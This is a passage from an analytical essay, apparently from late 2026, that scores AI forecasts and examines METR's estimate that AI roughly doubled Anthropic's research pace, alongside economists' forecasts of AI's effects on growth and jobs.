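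*AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent count from April 2026, gives a similar overall picture. It rates 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, 13 as "emerging" and only four as behind. The other nine can't be tested yet. The success rate rises to 61% without the untestable predictions, and to 87% without the emerging ones as well. These percentages are little evidence for or against the scenario's most important claims, which concern 2027. Predicting that agents would be impressive but unreliable in 2025 took much less foresight than predicting superintelligence two years later.

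### The critics' record

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthrough in mathematics. When he did so in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Within 15 months AI had solved a Millennium problem and hundreds of other open problems. Marcus's mistake was worse than most of the executives' misses, because calling something fantasy implies a probability near zero. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible.

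Marcus was right to doubt Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any one person by 2025. He offered to bet $1 million against it, but Musk didn't respond. Marcus deserves some credit for offering money, but not much for the forecast, since few AI researchers expected such AI by then. He has offered the same bet against Musk's claim for 2027.

At the end of 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage discussed a list of ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027, ranging from tasks ordinary people could manage to ones only exceptional people could. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He was assessing his own list, so his count needs the same caution as the AI Futures Project's self-assessment. Some of his examples are also hard to judge impartially, such as writing a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.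 But the list commits him to a date, and he and Brundage should be able to ask outsiders to grade it by then.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and long-standing critic of AI hype, has concentrated on machines in the physical world. When Marcus asked him about Musk's prediction of a billion humanoid robots, Brooks called it a "hallucination". He said that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person, and that the figure was rising by less than 0.1 a year. If he meant a tenth of a person's productivity, robots would need more than ten years to match people at that rate. His claim about current productivity seems to have held up, and his claim about the rate of improvement will face an early test in 2027, when Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

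Critics' long-range forecasts, like the panels', can be proved wrong before their deadlines but not proved right. Yann LeCun, another prominent sceptic of language models, has said that human-level AI is about a decade away, and AI Forecast Ledger can only mark this as pending. Executives often set short deadlines, so early scorecards will contain many of their failures. The critics' results so far come mostly from the fields where AI has moved fastest.

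### People who changed their minds

In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away, which he thought was just admitting ignorance. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he concludes that he had placed the burden of proof on people who predicted dramatic change but not on those who expected things to stay the same. He still couldn't name a principle that would have led him to the right answer. Yudkowsky, who argued with him at the time, had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, and neither foresaw that developers would get so far by making neural networks larger.

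Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, described a related difficulty in a comment on the post. He found the futurist Ray Kurzweil's methods unconvincing because they often amounted to assuming that exponential trends continue. But Kurzweil's predictions had turned out better than Norvig's own, and over the years Norvig had come to trust them more. A good record is a reason to listen to someone whose reasoning looks weak, though luck is hard to rule out with one forecaster and a few famous successes.

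Altman has also revised his view. In September 2026 he said that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on a short path to superintelligence, and that now "it may happen". Marcus finds this hard to reconcile with Altman's statement in August 2025 that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. The statements don't strictly conflict, since a system could match an expert at set questions and still be far from superintelligence. But his 2026 remark suggests that his public enthusiasm in 2025 exceeded his expectations.

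Lifland made a larger revision. In August 2026, his median date for an AI that could replace human programmers was January 2030, according to Lifland and colleagues. By November, he thought a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, reported in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated AI performance on almost every benchmark in 2025 but badly underestimated revenue. She forecast $17 billion for three leading companies, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion. For the end of 2026, she forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter.

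She also named five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026, with about 80% confidence in each. One was organising a typical wedding for 100 guests, including haggling with caterers and photographers. Another was writing a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. AI can clearly do this now, but she expected to be wrong about one of the five, so this miss alone doesn't show that she was overconfident.

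### Whether AI approached human reasoning in 2026

Von der Leyen told her budget conference in May 2025 that AI was expected to approach human reasoning in 2026. That year is almost over, and there is strong evidence both for and against the forecast.

The proofs of the Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis are the best evidence for her. Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for decades, and it would be odd to deny that solving them took some kind of reasoning. But critics question whether the ability extends beyond mathematics. Marcus (2026) wrote in October, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, that OpenAI's system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or could just be clever use of automatic proof-checking with no generality at all. He said nobody outside the company could tell which, because OpenAI had not described its procedure or its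 failure rate. This is much more careful than "pure fantasy", and it is fair given the published evidence.

The best evidence against her is *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), in which Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide how badly it can fail.

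A small error rate is enough to produce a drop of that size. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random would get all five tries right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). People also make mistakes when they answer the same question repeatedly, so a fair comparison would score them under the same rule. The exam is also harder for AI by design, because its makers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong.

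Much of the weakness is in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models think for longer helped far less with images than with text. If the 73% share also applies to the stricter score, perception explains about ten of the 14 missing percentage points. All 14 matter if human reasoning includes reading a picture correctly, but the remaining four or so matter most if it means drawing conclusions from facts already given.

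The claim has no agreed verdict because von der Leyen never said which of these she meant, how reliable an AI would have to be, or how close counts as "approaching". If the test is the hardest problem a system can solve, AI overtook nearly everyone in mathematics during 2026. If the test is never failing at tasks an ordinary adult finds easy, AI is close but not there. If the test is reasoning well in every kind of work, the evidence is too thin to decide. She was probably right on most readings because "approaching" is a weak word, but on the weakest reading her claim would already have been true when she made it.

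## Is AI speeding up its own development?

People who agree about what AI has done so far can still expect superintelligence decades apart, because they disagree about whether AI or people will do the research from here on. Today's systems are very strong at mathematics and programming but uneven at much else. If those strengths are enough to automate AI research, the systems could help build successors without the weaknesses, and superintelligence might follow quickly. Otherwise, progress will keep depending on people, and dates like LEAP's are easier to defend.

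The median expert on the LEAP panel gave 2050 as the middle date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. That is up to 24 years away. If the same work went twice as fast, it would take 12 years and finish in 2038. At five times the speed, it would finish in 2031. This assumes that AGI requires only a fixed amount of laboratory research, which favours early dates because some of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. A single doubling of speed would therefore bring the panel's date much closer, but the speed-up would have to keep growing to produce Amodei's or Kokotajlo's dates.

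Some people at AI companies expect AI to speed up its own development. Axios reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

### How the loop works, and what can limit it

Recursive self-improvement would mean an AI designing and developing its successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that "we are not there yet." But a weaker form can start much earlier. AI writes code and runs experiments for human researchers, who find better training methods sooner and use them to train a better model. That model then does more of the work in the next round.

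Whether the rounds get shorter depends on how much each new model speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each round needs 1.2 times as much work as the last because researchers find the easy ideas first. The rounds then take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and so on, and the total never passes five years, however many rounds there are. If each model instead makes research 1.2 times as fast and each round needs 1.5 times as much work, the rounds take about 12 months, 15, 19 and 23, so progress slows down even though AI is still helping.

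In practice the numbers would change, most likely because of a bottleneck. For example, a research project might need 50 days of programming, 30 days of waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips, and 20 days of people deciding what to try and interpreting the results.

| What AI makes ten times faster | Programming | Experiments | Judgment | Total days | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
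| Nothing | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Programming | 5 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Programming and judgment | 5 | 30 | 2 | 37 | 2.7 |
| Everything | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

If programming takes 50 days of a 100-day project, even instant programming would only double the speed, because the other 50 days of work remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already reached it, because Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

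The table assumes that researchers can't work around a shortage, though, and they often can. With cheap programming, a team can write software that uses its chips more efficiently, or plan its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. Economists often describe this kind of flexibility with a Cobb–Douglas formula. If labour and computing matter equally, it is

research output = √(labour × computing)

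Ten times the labour on the same chips then gives about 3.2 times the output, and a hundred times the labour gives ten times. Returns diminish, but output has no ceiling. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over whether the limit on chips is more like a fixed number of days that nobody can shorten or a scarce resource that people can learn to use better.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if other work took half of everyone's time and nobody could speed it up, a company that directed its effort sensibly would never produce more than twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much by the second quarter of 2026, so either Claude is also speeding up some of the other work or many of the extra lines are worth little. Some of Kwa's colleagues reject his assumptions, and The Decoder described the real gain in productivity as unclear.

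### What METR found inside Anthropic

Measuring how fast AI models improve might settle this question, which counting code can't. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records and what Anthropic staff told it.

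In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

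The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives the details:

| Way of estimating the growth since October 2025 | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

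The estimate also depends on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that there was one jump, when Anthropic built Mythos, and no other change of pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump less plausible.

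METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On the main estimate, AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), the same figure the *AI 2027* team uses. On the estimate for all developers, AI alone would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

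*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most important finding for superintelligence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are also missing. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that it and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

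### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on how much computing goes into training it and how efficiently the training methods use that computing. Suppose that more computing and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing still contributes one unit, doubling total progress from two units to four requires three units from better methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. If better methods had contributed two-thirds of the earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three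 to allow for some uncertainty.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, if computing doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of the increase in output, so two to three times the output requires four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra estimates that perhaps ten times the labour is needed, with wide uncertainty.

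She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The match impresses me less because METR has cast doubt on this sort of evidence.

In May, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the company's overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure for acceleration. If it is 1.4 instead of two, and computing and methods contribute equally, methods have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and the labour needed rises about 3.2-fold instead of ninefold. A threefold gain would still be remarkable, but it would leave much more room for doubt about whether the loop is compounding. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could be less than a year away comes from extrapolating the twofold acceleration and assuming that the loop does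 compound.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 estimated that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's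 Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as basing the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

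The announcement therefore adds less evidence than the word "met" suggests, because it is largely a forecast from a company whose staff already expected fast progress. However, the gap between 1.9 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, so whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold in any given month means little.

### What the surveys expected

Most surveys predate this evidence. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, slightly more than half of the researchers asked about an intelligence explosion said the argument for one had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly right.

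The question was about technological progress becoming more than ten times faster, which is a high bar. By the arithmetic in the table of research days, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work that nobody can speed up took less than a tenth of the original time. The question also covered technology in general, including fields where experiments are slow, so a researcher could reject the argument for medicine and still accept it for AI. A doubling at one AI company doesn't show that either group was right.

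LEAP's fourth wave covered AI research, but its questions about technology companies are only weak indicators of whether AI is improving itself. The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 are more informative. They implied that growth in METR's time horizon would slow sharply after the end of the year, whereas anyone who expected a strong feedback loop would have forecast faster growth. The typical panellist either doubted that the loop would start by then or expected something else to hold it back.

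### Faster at what?

METR's central estimate covers tasks with clear answers, which a computer or another model can grade. Developers can train AI directly on such tasks, so it isn't surprising that AI is improving quickly at them. But when researchers try to develop a new approach to AI, nobody can say in advance what a correct answer looks like, and it may take years to learn whether the idea was good. If superintelligence needs several such ideas, as Newport believes, AI could double the pace of benchmark progress every year without bringing superintelligence much closer. One reader of Kwa's post described something similar in product development, where the reader's team could test more ideas in code for less money but found good ones about as often as before.

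METR's findings partly support this objection. According to Chan and Huamani, METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described only "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon be able to do so.

But METR measured how good the finished models were, which is a better test than counting lines of code or asking staff how productive they feel. If human judgment were a hard limit on today's research, the models should not have started improving so much faster. Much of AI research is also well specified, because a team can train a small model and see whether a change helps. The objection is much stronger against the claim that this speedup will continue until AI surpasses people at everything. The methods that have worked so far may stop producing gains, and then the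 lack of new ideas would matter a great deal.

Sceptics also have good reason to distrust the source of the evidence. Anthropic supplied the data, decided what the public could see, and was about to sell shares. All the most detailed evidence is about Anthropic, and the estimate falls when METR includes other companies. Readers who distrust Anthropic have to rely on METR's judgment of documents that almost nobody else has read.

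However, METR found that Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration. METR's own team hadn't expected a large speed-up, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes it less likely that METR found what it was looking for, but METR and Anthropic could still have made the same mistake because they worked from the same internal records.

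The oldest objection is that people have been predicting an intelligence explosion since I. J. Good in 1965. The long wait proves little by itself, but the history of computing strengthens the objection. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. This feedback loop produced steady exponential growth without an explosion, because each generation of chips was harder to design and make than the last. A sceptic can reasonably expect the same of AI research, with AI's growing help mostly needed to maintain the pace of progress.

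The usual reply to the comparison with chip design is that design software never replaced the engineers. Their number grew slowly, so human labour continued to limit progress. A company with AI that could do a researcher's entire job could add researchers as fast as it could add chips, and each new model would improve all of them at once. That would be a new situation, but it requires full automation, which Anthropic says it hasn't reached. Until then, the comparison is fair, and a year of faster progress isn't enough to refute it.

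### Measurements that would separate the views

Another year of the same data would help more than any argument. Cotra reasons that ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at double the old rate. If progress stayed at that rate, AI could still be helping more each year, but not yet enough to make progress keep accelerating.

| What to measure | If the loop is compounding | If bottlenecks are winning |
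|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rate of progress in late 2027, against the rate before October 2025 | Well above double | Near double or falling, though AI does more of the work |
| Progress on messy tasks that experts grade blind | Speeds up along with benchmark scores | Hardly changes |
| Improvement in training methods for each unit of experimental computing | Rises with each new model | Levels off |
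| Share of a project's time spent waiting for chips or for human decisions | Stays small, or shrinks | Grows until it takes up most of the project |

The second row is the most relevant to whether faster benchmark progress leads to new ideas. The fourth would replace the made-up numbers of days in the earlier example with real ones, which a company could collect from its own project records.

Measuring AI's effect on individual researchers is getting harder. The cleanest method is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. METR did this with programmers in 2025, but when it tried again, developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and the most enthusiastic AI users may not have taken part. In February, METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put people off. A company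 could avoid some of these problems by giving different teams different generations of its models, since most researchers would object less to working with last year's AI than to working without any.

The companies have begun to publish their own measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure helps track automation, but a high share doesn't show that research is going faster.

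OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record of pretraining loss in November, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. It lets outsiders compare pretraining progress at the two companies without relying on benchmarks that developers may have trained for. It doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, including much of what models have learned about science and programming.

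*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion, or rule one out, before it happens. It found that the public evidence depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. METR's access to Anthropic improves on that. Repeating the study at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with fewer redactions, would show whether the doubling is limited to one company.

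## What AI was expected to do to society, and what has been measured

Faster research at Anthropic doesn't by itself change how a hospital or a law firm works, so the LEAP panel made separate forecasts about work, electricity, transport and private life. A few of these forecasts can now be compared with events.

### Five forecasts for 2030

In mid-2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to spread quickly through American life by 2030 and office jobs to grow slowly. The table gives the forecasts Murphy and colleagues published and the yearly growth each would require.

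| Forecast for the United States | Starting figure | Median for 2030 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours that generative AI assists | 4.1% (November 2024) | 18% | 27% |
| Share of electricity that goes to AI | 1% (2024) | 7% | 38% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% (July 2025) | 15% | 18% |
| Ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% | 105% |
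| White-collar jobs | January 2025 level | 2% more | 0.3% |

LEAP will settle its question about work hours with a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, in which a representative sample of people report their own AI use. Most forecasters expected AI to be used in 4% of work hours by the end of 2025, and Todd reports that the figure was 5.7%. This looks like another underestimate, but the panellists had seen a starting figure of only 2%. The researchers behind the series later published a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. At that midpoint, use had already reached 4% before the panel made its forecasts.

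If Todd's figure comes from the revised series, the forecasters underestimated the level of use and overestimated its growth. They expected use to double, but it grew by about 40%. Extending the same two data points to 2030 gives about 13% if use rises by the same number of percentage points each year, and about 26% if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. The median expert forecast 18%.

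Nobody publishes an official figure for AI's electricity use, so LEAP's 1% is an estimate. The panel will count all the electricity that specialised AI servers use, whatever they are doing. The median forecast of 7% is fairly high, given that a 2025 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which panellists could consult, expected all data centres together to use between 4.6% and 9.1% of US electricity in 2030.

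Forecasts for driverless cars start from a share of 0.27%, or about 36,000 Waymo trips a day out of 13.6 million ride-hailing trips. One expert noted that Waymo was more than doubling its trips every year. Six doublings would bring the share to 17%, so the median forecast of 20% roughly requires that pace to continue until the end of 2030. The median superforecaster expected 8%, about one and a third doublings fewer, and a 16-month delay in Waymo's expansion would account for the difference. Doubters on the panel thought a longer delay likely, because success in Phoenix doesn't carry over easily to Boston.

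The companionship question may be easier to satisfy than it looks, because LEAP will also accept polls that ask about emotional support or social interaction. The 6% comes from a poll by the research centre AP-NORC, which let people decide what "companionship" meant. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice after a bad day might say no to that poll but yes to one about emotional support.

The white-collar forecast covers six occupations, including lawyers, architects and financial managers. If the recent trend continued, their total employment would grow by 6.8%. Software developers hold more than a third of the jobs in this group, so the forecast depends heavily on them. If their number fell by 10%, employment in the other five occupations would have to grow by about 9% for the total to rise by 2%. LEAP also didn't ask how much of the slowdown AI would cause.

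### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about causes more directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also issued as National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35046. Between October 2025 and February 2026, participants forecast the US economy as they expected it to develop, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, which is much the same as LEAP's, AI can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive.

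The participants were 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They spent an average of eight hours on the survey, much longer than LEAP's experts do, but only 3% of the experts invited finished it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, describes the 69 as "leading economists", although only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names the researchers tried to recruit.

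| Economists' median forecast | 2025 | 2030, as expected | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, as expected | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in GDP | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

The growth rates are five-year averages. Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra workers and equipment don't explain, so better technology should show up there.

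Economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, yet they expected economic growth to stay close to its recent rate. This is partly because they gave rapid progress only a 14% chance, so the nearly one extra percentage point of growth it would bring adds little more than a tenth of a point to the average. They also expected businesses to take decades to make full use of AI, as happened with electricity and personal computers, and an ageing population and trade wars to cancel some of the gains.

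In the rapid scenario, where machines outperform people at most tasks, the American economy would grow 3.5% a year and be worth $54.7 trillion by 2050. That is a quarter more than the $43.7 trillion implied by economists' main forecast. The growth rate is still surprisingly ordinary for such a scenario, since the United States achieved it over a whole decade as recently as 1992–2001.

Some economists consider it far too low. Trammell and Korinek have reviewed models in which AI automates both production and research, and growth keeps accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote that there is about an even chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Erdil expects full automation around 2040. Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, calculates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because many of the tasks it can help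 with are of low value or hard to automate reliably.

Individual economists were also unsure of their own forecasts. For 2050 with rapid AI progress, the typical economist gave a range of 1% to 7% growth, meant to have an 80% chance of including the actual figure. The median AI expert expected 5.3%, close to the 5% that LEAP's median expert later gave for advanced economies under similar assumptions.

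Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement about the economy in the long run was about how a given level of AI progress would affect it, rather than how likely that progress was. For example, two economists might both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one might expect it to bring 3% growth and the other 10%. An earlier paper by Cunningham had argued instead that economists mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. If Karger and colleagues are right, better forecasts of AI's abilities, even a reliable arrival date for superintelligence, would leave much of the economic disagreement unresolved.

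Contrary to the usual worry about office jobs, the economists expected rapid AI progress to shrink the share of workers in skilled trades and industrial work more than the white-collar share. They forecast that white-collar workers would make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, almost the same as today, while skilled trades and industrial work would fall from 13% to 8%. Superforecasters expected the white-collar share to fall to 16%. Karger and colleagues compared economists' forecasts for particular occupations with a standard measure of how much of each job a language model could speed up, and found no relationship. Either the economists thought that speeding up a job doesn't usually eliminate it, or they weren't thinking about language models when they ranked the jobs.

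### Amodei's warning about unemployment

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Economists expected a rate of only about 6% in 2030, even in a scenario of rapid AI progress. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because the unemployment rate excludes people who have given up looking for a job.

It is fairer to compare the share of adults who would have a job, which is

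participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

| Forecast | In work or looking | Unemployment | Adults with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, for comparison | 62.6% | 4% | 60% |
| Economists, rapid AI, 2030 | 59.1% | 6% | 56% |
| Amodei's lower figure | 62.6% (assumed) | 10% | 56% |
| Amodei's upper figure | 62.6% (assumed) | 20% | 50% |

If AI progress is rapid, economists therefore expect about as few people to have jobs in 2030 as Amodei's lower figure implies. Part of the decline they expect comes from ageing, which would happen anyway, and the calculation combines medians from separate questions. But economists differ from Amodei mainly in how likely they think rapid progress is. His upper figure is well beyond anything the median economist expected by 2030.

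Karger and colleagues estimate how much of the decline in labour force participation by 2050 would be due to AI by comparing two scenarios. Economists expected 55.0% of adults to be in the labour force if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow. Applied to 270 million adults, the 4.2-point gap is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expect a more gradual decline, with total employment 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035.

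The earliest date in Amodei's warning, May 2026, has passed. By October Todd had seen no large effect on jobs, but the warning runs until May 2030, so it could still come true. For unemployment to rise from 4% to 10%, about ten million more Americans would have to be out of work and looking for a job.

Earlier predictions of this sort have failed. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* quotes the description of a programme about the microprocessor, which predicted that the chip would "cost millions of jobs". Computers did eliminate many jobs, but people found others. That is a good reason to doubt predictions of permanent mass unemployment, but a weaker one if AI could also do the new jobs. Some of LEAP's more pessimistic experts made this point about white-collar workers, who mostly handle language and data.

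### Fewer openings for the young

Any effect on jobs should appear first where AI can do much of the work and employers can simply stop hiring. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, up from a relative decline of 13% in the 2025 version of their paper. The new paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement" because the effect hasn't spread to the workforce as a whole.

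The 19% gap is relative to the comparison group, so it isn't the share of exposed jobs that have gone. For example, if employment rose by 10% in the comparison group and fell by 11% in exposed jobs, the gap would be 19% (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Wages rose in the exposed jobs in the 2025 data, which is puzzling if employers wanted fewer workers. Murphy and colleagues suggested that fewer people may have been seeking the work, while Karger and colleagues thought that firms were employing fewer but more experienced people. That change in staffing can raise average pay without anybody getting a rise. If a team has four juniors on $60,000 and six seniors on $120,000, its average salary is $96,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average becomes $105,000.

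Evidence from other countries makes it less certain that AI is responsible. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not linked to their employers' adoption of generative AI. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

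The largest American estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. They calculate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer people, not to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

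The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the shortfall of 1.5 million is an estimate based on the assumption that white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic and faced higher interest rates afterwards, which could explain some of the shortfall. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would be only about 15% of the extra unemployment needed to reach Amodei's lower figure.

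Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced openings for young people in some occupations, but they don't show by how much. The Danish method is the most useful to repeat because it compares employers that use AI with employers that don't. If AI is the cause, the decline should be larger at employers that use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations, so they can't rule out some other change that hit the same occupations at the same time.

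### More code, but not much more software

AI helps programmers more than workers in any other occupation, so higher output should be easiest to see in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

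Much of the gain disappears between writing code and releasing a product, because people still have to decide what to build, test it and fix problems. The Cobb–Douglas formula used earlier for AI research gives a rough estimate of coding's share of the work. If 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases, and nothing else changes, coding accounts for only about a quarter of what goes into a release. This is approximate because the 2.8 comes from a 180% increase, which was the top of a range.

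The extra releases may also be worth less than the old ones. A programmer with AI might finish a small tool that had never seemed worth the time, and few people would download it. But counts of releases and downloads could also miss some of the benefit, because software that a company writes for its own use may save it a lot of money without appearing in either.

### Expected risks and benefits

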